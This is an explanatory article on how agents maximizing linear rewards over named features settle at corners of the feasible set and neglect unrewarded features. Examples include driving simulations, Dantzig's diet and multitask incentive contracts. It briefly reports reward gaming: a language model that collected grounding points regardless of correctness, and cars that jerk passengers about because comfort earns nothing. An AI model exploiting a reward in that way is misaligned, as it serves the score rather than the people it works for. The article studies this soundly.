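# Why optimizing a linear reward over named features produces extreme behavior

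## What is a linear reward over named features, and why do people use one?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. A common way to define that score is a linear reward: people choose a few measurable features of the task, give each a weight for how much it counts, and add up the weighted values. Researchers have built such rewards for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models. Programs that maximize them tend to push whatever the sum rewards as far as it will go, sometimes at the expense of things the sum leaves out.

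The field has a small vocabulary. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, for instance the software that drives a simulated car. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: where the cars are, how fast they are moving, which way they point. An *action* is whatever the agent does next, such as braking or turning the wheel. Each action leads to a new state, and the whole run of states and actions from start to finish is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns to every state a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is a number for each step, the *return* is the total over the trajectory, and training is a search for the policy with the highest average return. (Many methods also discount, meaning that a reward counts for a little less the later it arrives.)

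### Scoring a car by hand

Picture a car on a straight road, with another car cutting in ahead of it. The scene comes from Driver, a simple two-dimensional simulation that turns up in several papers on learning rewards from people. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describe it with four quantities: distance to the other car, speed, heading angle, and distance to the closest lane center. Each is a *feature*, a measurable quantity of a state or trajectory that a designer has named. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a feature in the reward, and a linear reward is the weighted sum:

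R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Here is one with made-up weights, taking distances in meters, speed in meters per second, and heading as degrees away from the direction of the road:

R = 0.1 × distance to other car + 0.5 × speed − 0.2 × heading − 2 × distance to lane center

We can compare two short drives, with three snapshots of each. The car brakes and hangs back in drive A, but accelerates and overtakes in drive B.

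| | Distance to other car | Speed | Heading | Distance to lane center | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, start | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, middle | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, end | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| **A, total** | 65 | 52 | 0 | 0 | **32.5** |
| B, start | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, middle | 10 | 24 | 5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| B, end | 10 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **B, total** | 40 | 72 | 5 | 1.5 | **36** |

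B scores 3.5 points more than A. The overtaking maneuver loses points in the middle row, where the car is close to its neighbor, off-center and slightly askew, but the extra speed more than makes up for them. Raising the weight on distance from 0.1 to 0.3 puts A ahead, with 45.5 points to B's 44.

B's return is the same if we first total each feature and then apply the weights: 0.1 × 40 + 0.5 × 72 − 0.2 × 5 − 2 × 1.5 = 36. So a trajectory affects its return only through its feature totals. Two drives with the same four totals get the same return, even if they feel different to a passenger.

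"Linear" describes how the features combine, so each feature can itself be a nonlinear function. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same driving scene, but its speed feature is −(v − 1)², where v is the car's speed in the simulator's units. This feature is highest at v = 1, so maximizing it makes the car hold that speed, whereas maximizing raw speed makes the car drive as fast as it can.

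Still, the sum may not match what the passenger wants. The *true reward* (or true utility) is what the person wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy* is the reward the agent gets instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what goes into the utility of a drive: progress toward the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. The four features above cover only a small part of that list.

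### Where the weights come from

A designer can choose the weights directly. The reward published with CARLA, an open urban driving simulator, gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed, and subtracts 2 points if the whole car moves onto the sidewalk. It also has terms for collision damage and for straying into the other lane. With these weights, two meters of progress make up for a trip onto the sidewalk.

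These numbers seldom come from a theory. Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers about how they had chosen their driving rewards, and received explanations for eight papers. In all eight cases, the researchers had followed much the same process. They wrote a linear reward, trained the agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or features until the driving looked acceptable. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. Knox and colleagues point out that tuning by eye may fit the reward to the situations the designer happened to test, with unknown effects elsewhere.

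Another way is to observe an expert and find a reward that the expert's behavior would maximize. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). One difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behavior. For example, if every weight is zero, any driving is optimal. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gave a method that works despite this ambiguity. It assumes that the expert maximizes a linear reward over known features, then looks for a policy whose average feature totals come close to the expert's.

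Linearity is what makes this work. Write μ for the list of a policy's average feature totals, and w for the expert's unknown weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the step:

|w·μ(agent) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(agent) − μ(expert)‖

If the weights have length at most 1, the difference in score between agent and expert can be no bigger than the distance between their two lists of feature totals. So an agent that closely matches the expert's totals does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even though, as Abbeel and Ng say, the algorithm may never recover that reward. The argument requires the expert's reward to be linear in the listed features. If the expert also cared about something that is not on the list, matching the totals does not ensure that the agent does well on it.

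Later versions allow for experts who make mistakes. They assume that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its return, so higher-return trajectories are more likely. With the made-up weights above, an expert would be about 33 times as likely to produce drive B as drive A (e^3.5 ≈ 33). Bayes' rule can then be used to calculate the probability of every possible set of weights from a set of demonstrations.

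Demonstrations are not always to be had, though. Robot arms with many joints are hard to operate, and Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study in which people preferred a car more timid than their own demonstrations. *Preference learning* asks for less. The person sees two trajectories and picks one, and the learner infers the weights from a series of such choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in return:

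P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(B) − R(A)))

With the original weights the difference is 3.5, so the formula gives a 97% chance that the person picks B. With the distance weight at 0.3 the difference is −1.5 and the chance is 18%. Suppose the person picks A. The probability of that answer is about 3% under the original weights and 82% under the alternative, so if both sets of weights looked equally plausible beforehand, the alternative is now about 28 times as plausible. This one answer is strong evidence about how much the person minds being close to other cars. Bıyık and colleagues use a slightly different curve, the cumulative normal distribution, with much the same effect.

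The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards inside it, but they may not. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape that lowers its reward. The first clip has the higher sum, yet most people would presumably prefer the second. The researchers propose modeling choices by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available, and in their experiments this predicted human choices better. This question about how people choose arises whether or not the reward is linear.

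### Why a weighted sum

People use a linear reward mainly because it has so few parameters to learn. With four features, there are four unknown weights, or three if only the ranking of trajectories matters, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. This matters a lot when the data come from a person, who will answer only so many questions. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, asked the participants in their user study just ten questions per task. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that a robot that learns from its user on the job cannot collect enough data to learn a reward from raw observations, so it has to restrict itself to a small space of possible rewards. Simulations by Bıyık and colleagues partly support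 this. When the simulated person's reward was linear, a linear model learned it faster than a more flexible one, although the flexible one could reach the same accuracy.

Linear rewards are also convenient to compute with. Because only feature totals matter, a reward can be learned from comparisons of drives that never happened. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) draws feature totals at random from plausible ranges to create pairs of imaginary trajectories that differ in at most two features, then asks which trajectory in each pair is better. Each answer gives a linear inequality in the weights, and if the answers contain no mistakes, standard software finds weights that satisfy them all.

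A person can also read a linear reward, which Katz and colleagues give as a reason for learning a reward with few parameters. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one so that an analyst can see which behaviors the learned weights encourage or discourage. However, a weight's size depends on its feature's unit, so it doesn't show by itself how much the feature matters. If the example car's speed is measured in km/h instead of m/s, its weight has to shrink from 0.5 to about 0.14 to leave the reward unchanged.

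A linear reward is convenient, but it counts each term separately. Being ten meters from another car is worse at 100 km/h than in a parking lot, but the sum penalizes it equally in both places. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes the same property in a reward that added points for correctness to points for grounding (backing an answer with evidence). The model earned the grounding points whether or not the answer was right. A designer can get around this by adding a product, such as closeness times speed, as another feature, but only if they think of that product first. The fraud paper does something similar.

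Researchers know these limits but still use linear rewards. Bıyık and colleagues call the linear assumption "very limiting" and drop it, while Katz and colleagues keep the weighted sum and add a feature supplied by a neural network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a weighted linear combination as the typical reward in its field. Among papers from October 2026, Merker and colleagues adopt a linear reward for their preference queries, and so does the work on language-guided robots. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits one to patients' trajectories with the Bradley–Terry formula, though its features are clusters found by an algorithm rather than quantities named by a person.

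### Extremes, drift and harm

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: rewarded features go to extremes, features that the reward leaves out drift or fall, and the person ends up worse off. None of them implies the next, so an agent that pushes speed to the limit does not necessarily make the passenger suffer.

Put the example car on an empty, straight road, where there is no other car to keep away from. Since a weighted sum has no favorite middle value, the best the agent can do is drive at top speed, dead straight, in the exact center of the lane. All three features are at the limits of their range, and two of those limits are just where a passenger would want them. Suppose the passenger also cares about the temperature in the cabin, which is absent from the reward. A thermostat holds it at 21 degrees whatever the car is doing. The rewarded features have gone to extremes and the unmentioned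 one has not moved. (Nor do extremes have to hurt: in a mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot with a linear reward sometimes pleased users whose favorite target lay near the edge of its range.)

Drives A and B can illustrate drift without harm if we add that the passenger dislikes sudden acceleration. Leaving a feature out of the reward makes the agent indifferent to it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that earns points for progress but none for comfort, and so may well learn to jerk its passengers about. Here the agent picks B, which scores 36 points to A's 32.5, and comfort falls. Whether the passenger is worse off overall depends on how much comfort matters. The true reward might be the same four-feature sum minus a penalty for discomfort, with A's braking gentle enough to incur none. If the penalty for B is 1 point, B's true reward is 35, and the passenger is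 still better off than with A, so giving up some comfort was a fair trade. If the penalty is 5 points, B's true reward is 31, and the passenger would have been better off staying behind the other car. The agent overtakes in both cases because its reward doesn't include the penalty.

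## Why does a linear reward pick a corner, and can better weights prevent it?

The car on the empty road could improve every rewarded feature at once, but features usually compete. A car that goes faster needs more room to stop, and a robot that hurries with a cup of coffee may spill it. When features compete, the agent's behavior depends on the weights and on its *feasible set*, which is all the combinations of feature values it can bring about.

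Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between two features, x and y, where more of each is better. The feasible set is every pair (x, y) with x + y at most 10 and neither feature below 0. On a graph, this set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

If x has a weight of 0.51 and y has a weight of 0.49, an even split of effort, (5, 5), scores 5.0. Moving one unit of effort from y to x loses 0.49 points and gains 0.51, for a net gain of 0.02. Each further unit moved adds the same amount, until no effort is left on y. The best point is therefore (10, 0), which scores 5.1.

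With the weights swapped, the best point is (0, 10). With equal weights, every point on the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10) scores 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle of the edge to either end. A designer who wants something in between therefore can't reliably get it by adjusting the weights. Lowering the weight on x from 0.9 to 0.51, and raising the weight on y to match, leaves the best point at (10, 0). Lowering it by another 0.02 moves the best point to (0, 10).

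### The corner theorem

The same thing happens with any number of features, provided that the feasible set is bounded and has flat sides. Such a set is called a *polytope*, such as a polygon in two dimensions or a cube or pyramid in three. A *corner* (or vertex) is a point of the set that is not a mixture, or weighted average, of other points in it. For example, 30% of one point plus 70% of another is a mixture. The theorem is that a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. The proof has three steps.

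1. Every point is a mixture of corners. From any point that isn't a corner, walk in a straight line, staying inside the set, until you reach the end of it. Then go back and walk the opposite way. The starting point lies between the two stopping places, so it is a mixture of them. Each stopping place is on a side with fewer dimensions than the part you started in, so you can repeat the walk within that side, and so on until only corners are left. (The walks always end, because the set is bounded.)

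2. The score of a mixture is the same mixture of the scores. This is where linearity comes in. The point (5, 4), for example, is 50% of (10, 0), 40% of (0, 10) and 10% of (0, 0). With weights 0.51 and 0.49 those corners score 5.1, 4.9 and 0, and 0.5 × 5.1 + 0.4 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.51. Scoring the point directly gives the same answer: 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 4 = 4.51.

3. An average can't be bigger than the biggest number in it. So no point scores higher than the best corner.

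In symbols, if a point p is a mixture of corners c1, ..., ck with nonnegative shares λ1, ..., λk that sum to 1, then

w·p = λ1(w·c1) + ... + λk(w·ck) ≤ the largest of w·c1, ..., w·ck

A point between corners can equal the best score only if every corner in its mixture does too, as in the tie we saw with equal weights. Better weights can therefore move the agent to a better corner, but they can't make it prefer a point between corners.

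The chosen corner isn't always extreme. Suppose that neither x nor y can go above 6. The feasible set now has corners at (6, 4) and (4, 6). Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to (6, 4), which most people would call moderate, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The moderation comes from the limits and has little to do with the weights.

Whether a corner is bad for a person depends on their true reward, so the theorem alone doesn't show that it is. If their true reward is 0.51x + 0.49y, then (10, 0) is the best they can get. If the true weights are reversed, (10, 0) gives them 4.9 instead of the 5.1 they could get at (0, 10), a loss of only 4% even though the agent chose the opposite corner. The loss is much bigger if the first few units of each feature matter most. For a person whose true reward is √x + √y, the corner gives about 3.2 and the even split about 4.5.

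### George Dantzig's diet

Maximizing or minimizing a linear function within flat limits is called *linear programming*, and its corner solutions have surprised people since the 1940s. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which solves such problems by stepping from one corner to a better one. He recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that an early test was to find the cheapest diet that met a set of nutritional standards, using data from the economist George Stigler. The problem had 77 foods and 9 equations. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days solving it and found a diet that cost $39.69 a year. Stigler had found one for $39.93 by a clever form of trial and error.

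A corner of this feasible set can contain at most as many foods as there are equations, so the cheapest diet leaves out at least 68 of the 77. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's remark that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Professional dieticians' low-cost diets at the time cost two or three times as much, because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler also observed that a slightly higher budget would buy a lot more variety. Likewise, moving from (10, 0) to (5, 5) in the triangle lowers the score by only 0.1.

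In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals. The program could choose from more than 500 foods but had to stay under 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig's complaint about diets was that they left him hungry, so he had the program maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

The first menu was a bit odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so all of its weight counted as filling. The data must also have given it fewer than 3 calories a gallon, or the diet would have exceeded the calorie limit. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again. This time the menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements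 had no upper limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people have the sense not to eat too much.

Dantzig then set a maximum of three cubes a day, which he says is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. When he limited bran, the program replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife, Anne, then put him on her own diet, which used some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

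Geometry explains only some of these failures. The vinegar was a data error, and the bouillon appeared because nobody had limited salt. But the solutions kept including an absurd amount of one food, and when Dantzig ruled that food out, an absurd amount of another took its place. Adjusting the fullness scores might have changed which food it was, but the limits made the diet less extreme, just as the maximum of 6 did in the triangle.

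### When the limit is curved

Limits can also be curved. If x² + y² ≤ 100 replaces x + y ≤ 10, again with neither feature below 0, the feasible set is a quarter of a disk. The rate at which the agent can exchange x for y now depends on its position on the curve. From (10, 0), it can gain one unit of y by giving up about 0.05 of x. Halfway round the curve, the exchange is one for one, and near (0, 10), a small gain in y requires giving up much more x.

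The agent does best at the point where the exchange rate matches the ratio of the weights, which on this curve is

(x, y) = 10 × (w1, w2) / √(w1² + w2²)

| Weights on x and y | Best point if x + y ≤ 10 | Best point if x² + y² ≤ 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (10, 0) | (9.9, 1.1) |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | (10, 0) | (7.2, 6.9) |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | anywhere on the edge | (7.1, 7.1) |
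| 0.49 and 0.51 | (0, 10) | (6.9, 7.2) |

On the curve, nearly equal weights give nearly equal amounts of each feature, and a small change in the weights makes a small change in the behavior. This helps designers because many real tradeoffs are curved. A car, for instance, needs far more fuel to gain its last few kilometers per hour than its first few.

In the top row of the table, however, y has no weight, and the agent ends up at (10, 0) whether the limit is flat or curved. Curvature moderates only the features that the reward includes. Ignoring y is even more wasteful on the curve, because the agent gives up the last unit of y to gain only 0.05 of x.

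### Full throttle, full brake

Ignoring comfort and tire wear, the fastest way to drive from one stop line to the next and halt there is to accelerate as hard as the car can, then brake as hard as it can at the right moment. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*, and they have known since the 1950s that it is the best strategy for a large class of minimum-time problems. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use the theory behind it to explain why agents trained by reinforcement learning often do the same.

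They consider an action a between −1 and 1, such as full brake to full throttle, which has a linear effect on how the system moves. The agent earns a reward that depends on the state, and may also pay a cost c(a) for the action. A classical result called Pontryagin's maximum principle then says that, at each moment, the best action maximizes

k × a − c(a)

where k is the value of a push in the positive direction at that moment, counting everything that follows from it. If actions cost nothing, this is a linear function on the line from −1 to 1, which is a polytope with two corners. The best action is 1 when k is positive and −1 when it is negative. (If k is exactly 0, the principle doesn't settle the matter.)

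The form of the cost makes a big difference, as a few values of k show:

| Value of a push (k) | Best action with no cost | Best action if the cost is the size of a | Best action if the cost is a² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the cost is proportional to the size of the action, like a simple charge for fuel, the best action can also be zero, but not anything between zero and the extremes. A squared cost generally leads to intermediate actions.

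In this argument, the action goes to extremes because it enters the problem linearly. The state reward can have any shape, so making it nonlinear doesn't prevent extreme actions. But extreme actions don't have to produce extreme features. A car that switches rapidly between throttle and brake may hold a very steady speed while making its passengers sick.

Seyde and colleagues tested this on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite benchmark. They trained agents with four learning algorithms, first allowing any action in the range and then only the two extremes. The restricted agents generally did about as well. Many of the unrestricted agents learned to use the extremes anyway, especially in tasks where the agent had to spin an object with a finger or make a two- or four-legged robot move. But in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart and penalized large actions, the agent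 swung the pole up with extreme actions and then kept it upright with tiny ones. Such penalties can, however, discourage the agent from exploring.

The squared cost is useful for more than robots, because it shows how to get curvature while keeping a weighted sum. We can treat a and −a² as two features. The combinations that the agent can reach then lie on a parabola, and the best point slides along it smoothly as the weights change. The speed feature −(v − 1)² that Katz and colleagues used works in a similar way. In both cases, the moderation comes from a choice of features, and the designer has to know in advance that a middle value is desirable. (It can take a lot of features: Bıyık and colleagues note that a linear reward for their mini-golf robot might need the distance to each target separately.)

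### From points to policies

So far the agent has simply picked a point. In reinforcement learning it picks a policy, and the features depend on a long series of decisions whose outcomes may be partly random. It is not obvious that the set of possible results has flat sides. To see that it does, we need the *occupancy measure*, which records how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state:

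η(s, a) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, ... of γ^t × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1.

A simple example is a car that is always in the same state, on an empty road, and each second drives either fast or slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the seconds count for 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. A policy of always driving fast has an occupancy of 10 for "fast" and 0 for "slow," or (10, 0). Always driving slowly gives (0, 10), and picking "fast" 30% of the time gives (3, 7). The occupancies of all possible policies form the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which is the sloping edge of the triangle we started with. The ends of the line are the occupancies of the two *deterministic* policies, meaning those that never leave an action to chance.

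*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result for finitely many states and actions. The possible occupancy measures are exactly the mixtures of those produced by deterministic policies, so they form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same polytope by its sides, using linear constraints. These require the discounted time an agent spends in a state to equal its chance of starting there plus its discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of states. With 2 actions, 10 states give 1,024 deterministic policies and 20 states give over a million.

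A policy's return is the sum of each entry of its occupancy measure times the reward for that state and action, so it is linear on this polytope. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, like finding the cheapest diet, and at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

The possible feature totals also form a polytope, the *feature polytope*, because they are a linear function of the occupancy measure. If a second of fast driving gives 3 units of progress and 1 of comfort, and a second of slow driving gives 1 of progress and 2 of comfort, always driving fast yields totals of (30, 10) and always driving slowly yields (10, 20). The 30% policy yields (16, 17), which lies on the line between them. The feature polytope may have fewer dimensions than the polytope of occupancy measures, but each of its corners still comes from at least one deterministic policy.

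A designer who can only set weights on a few named features can't single out every corner. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that every corner of the polytope of state frequencies is optimal for some reward. But that reward may need a separate value for every state, and a linear reward over four features has only four numbers to adjust. When the polytope is projected down to four dimensions, many of its corners end up in the interior, and no choice of the four weights can single out the policies at those corners.

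The same jumps appear in an example by Karwowski and colleagues with two states and two actions. As the proxy differs more from the true reward, the optimal policy stays at one corner until the difference passes a threshold, then jumps to another. By contrast, *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) reports that trying evenly spaced weights can produce a set of very similar trajectories. The route a learning algorithm takes to its corner also matters, as a later section explains.

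The flat-sided picture is exact only for finite problems. With continuous states and actions, such as steering angles, there may be infinitely many corners and the boundary can be curved, as in the quarter disk.

### What moderate behavior says about the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward weights from behavior, where the geometry causes a different problem. Suppose an expert's feature totals μ are strictly inside the feature polytope, so that a small enough step in any direction gives totals that another policy could achieve. We want to find which weights w make this expert optimal.

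A small step in the direction of the weights, from μ to μ + εw, raises the score from w·μ to w·μ + ε‖w‖² unless every weight is zero. So an expert in the interior is exactly optimal only if every weight is zero. All behavior is then optimal, which is the degenerate solution Ng and Russell had to contend with.

The polytope may also have no thickness in some directions, like the line in the car example. Then the weights can be nonzero, but they must still give every policy the same score. A driver who goes fast 30% of the time can be optimal if progress has a weight of 1 and comfort a weight of 2, because every policy on the line then scores 50. The same weights fit a driver who goes fast 90% of the time equally well, so they don't explain why this one chose 30%. In a related result, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that any reward that makes a randomized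 policy a best response also makes its deterministic counterparts best responses.

An agent can imitate a moderate expert by matching the expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng proposed, but not just by maximizing a linear reward it has inferred. Methods that allow for mistakes produce definite weights for such an expert, but they do so by treating the expert's moderation as noise.

### Options that no weights select

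All of this assumes that the agent can mix its options, but sometimes it has to choose one. Suppose there are three possible behaviors, with feature values of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10).

The middle option is on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible points at which the agent cannot improve one feature without worsening another. Switching from (4, 4) to either alternative gains 6 units of one feature and loses all of the other, and plenty of people would rather stay put. Yet with weights a and b, neither of them negative, the three options score 10a, 4a + 4b and 10b. The average of the two outer scores is 5a + 5b. At least one of them must be as high as that average, and it beats 4a + 4b unless both weights are zero. So no weights select the middle option. (Two equal negative weights would, but only because they treat both features as harmful. Given the chance, an agent with those weights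 would choose (0, 0).)

If the middle option were (6, 6), it would win whenever x had between 40% and 60% of the total weight, because it would lie beyond the straight line between the outer options. A weighted sum can pick an option beyond that line, but not one behind it.

In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) already describe it as well known in multi-objective optimization that weighted sums reach every part of the Pareto frontier only when the frontier is convex, meaning free of dents. They also give a geometric explanation. Bouyssou calls this limitation a "folk remark" in the study of decisions with several criteria. The accompanying "folk theorem" is that any option that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is on the frontier.

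Dents in the Pareto frontier occur in ordinary robot planning problems. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to get past two obstacles and needs a route that is short but doesn't come too close to either. It can squeeze between the obstacles or go around them. Many routes are Pareto-optimal, but a planner that minimizes a weighted sum finds only a few of them, and no choice of weights makes it return one of the more intermediate routes. The frontier has a dent because the robot must go either between the obstacles or around them, and an obstacle blocks any route halfway between the two.

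### Does randomizing help?

Randomizing removes the problem if we judge policies by their average features. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both features. The dent in the frontier fills in, and (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that if policies can randomize, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal ones don't maximize any weighted sum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the result for randomizing policies to justify training on weighted sums.

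The theorem is correct but less useful to designers than it seems, partly because a policy that "maximizes" the reward may only tie for the maximum. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two actions with payoffs of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every way of randomizing between them is Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, they all tie. With any other positive weights, one action scores higher and the agent always takes it. A designer who wants a 60–40 mix can therefore make it one of the best policies, but can't make the agent choose it over the others.

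The other difficulty is that nobody experiences an average. Each time the agent tosses its coin, the result is (10, 0) or (0, 10), and no single run is moderate. Suppose a passenger judges a ride by whichever feature comes out worse, since a comfortable ride that never arrives is no use to them and neither is a fast one that makes them ill. The middle option is worth 4 to this passenger. The coin toss is worth 0 every time, even though its averages look better. (It is different if the agent randomizes many times within a single run. A car that chooses between fast and slow every second will have totals close to its average by the end of a long drive.)

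### Replacing the sum

If no weights give the right behavior, a designer can combine the features differently. Wilde and colleagues propose a weighted maximum, also known as Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an option by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum of its weighted costs.

We can apply the formula to the three behaviors by using each feature's shortfall from 10. The shortfalls are (0, 10) for the first option, (6, 6) for the middle one and (10, 0) for the last. With equal weights of 1, the largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10, so the agent picks the middle option. The formula has the same number of weights as the sum, and with a small extra term to break ties, it can select any option on the Pareto frontier. Qiu and colleagues recommend a version of it for reinforcement learning, partly because a designer can use it to select individual points on a flat edge.

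A weighted maximum is harder to optimize than a weighted sum, however. Wilde and colleagues show that finding the best path through a network with a weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. With a weighted sum, the same problem is an ordinary shortest-path search.

The Chebyshev formula also doesn't always work as well in practice as in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared it with the weighted sum in small simulated environments, using 11 settings of the weights. The weighted sum failed to find solutions in the dented parts of the frontier, as expected. The Chebyshev formula found several of them but still left gaps. With both formulas, the agents lost some good solutions they had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of reducing them to one score, found most of the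 frontier.

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) takes a similar approach to planning a robot's movements. Its planner drops the single score and keeps improving many undominated trajectories within one search, gradually approximating the entire frontier. A person or some further rule must then choose which one the robot follows.

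## What happens to the features the reward leaves out?

Maximizing a weighted sum of features, or searching the whole Pareto frontier, still accounts only for the listed features. The final values of the other features depend mainly on whether the agent can gain anything by changing them.

Suppose the agent again divides ten units of effort between x and y, but this time the reward is x. The agent can also set a third feature, z, anywhere from 0 to 10 without using any effort. The agent puts all its effort into x, which leaves y at 0. But z could end up anywhere in its range, because every value earns the same reward.

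Neither y nor z is in the reward, but only y competes with x for effort, so the agent *sacrifices* y. The other feature, z, *drifts*, which means that chance, habit or the way the software breaks ties will determine its value. For instance, a robot arm that can carry a cup equally well with its elbow high or low may keep whichever posture it tried first.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If we care about one of those variables, he added, the result may be very bad, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

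His warning can come true for both y and z, but for different reasons. No method that maximizes the reward can leave y above 0, whereas the final value of z depends on the method. Dantzig's simplex method moves to another corner only if that improves the score, so if it starts with z at either extreme, 0 or 10, it leaves z there. A method that moves through the inside of the feasible set will usually stop at an intermediate value of z and get the same reward.

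If a designer tries to repair the reward by adding z with a weight of 0.01, the agent raises z to 10 without lowering x. Adding y with the same weight changes nothing, because a unit of effort still adds 100 times as much reward when the agent puts it into x.

A feature left out of the reward can also improve if it helps a feature the reward includes. A racing driver who earns points only for the distance covered in an hour has a reason to look after the tires.

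### Paying for half of a job

Employers have the same problem when they pay for only part of what they want from a worker. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an argument over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may make more items of lower quality. If someone checks the quality, the worker may wear out the shared machines instead.

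Holmstrom and Milgrom show with a simple model that the critics could be right. A homeowner hires a contractor, who divides his attention between care (courtesy, detail, helpful advice) and finishing on time. The homeowner can measure timeliness, perhaps imperfectly, but not care. The contractor's pay is linear:

pay = α × measured timeliness + β

The effort is a burden to the contractor, but that burden depends only on his total attention, however he divides it. He is willing to do some work without any incentive. The homeowner values both care and timeliness, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her.

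If α is 0, the contractor does the amount of work he is willing to do and doesn't mind how he splits it, so he may as well split it the way the homeowner asks. If α is positive, every hour he moves from care to speed earns him more for the same effort, so he moves all of them and the job is worthless. If α is negative, he neglects speed and also works less. The best linear contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

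The size of the bonus doesn't change the split. A bonus of one cent reduces care to zero, as does a bonus of a thousand dollars, just as weights of 0.51 and 0.9 gave the same result in the triangle. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to sacrifice care because doing so earns nothing extra. The wage alone would leave the level of care undetermined, but the homeowner can set it by asking for the level they want.

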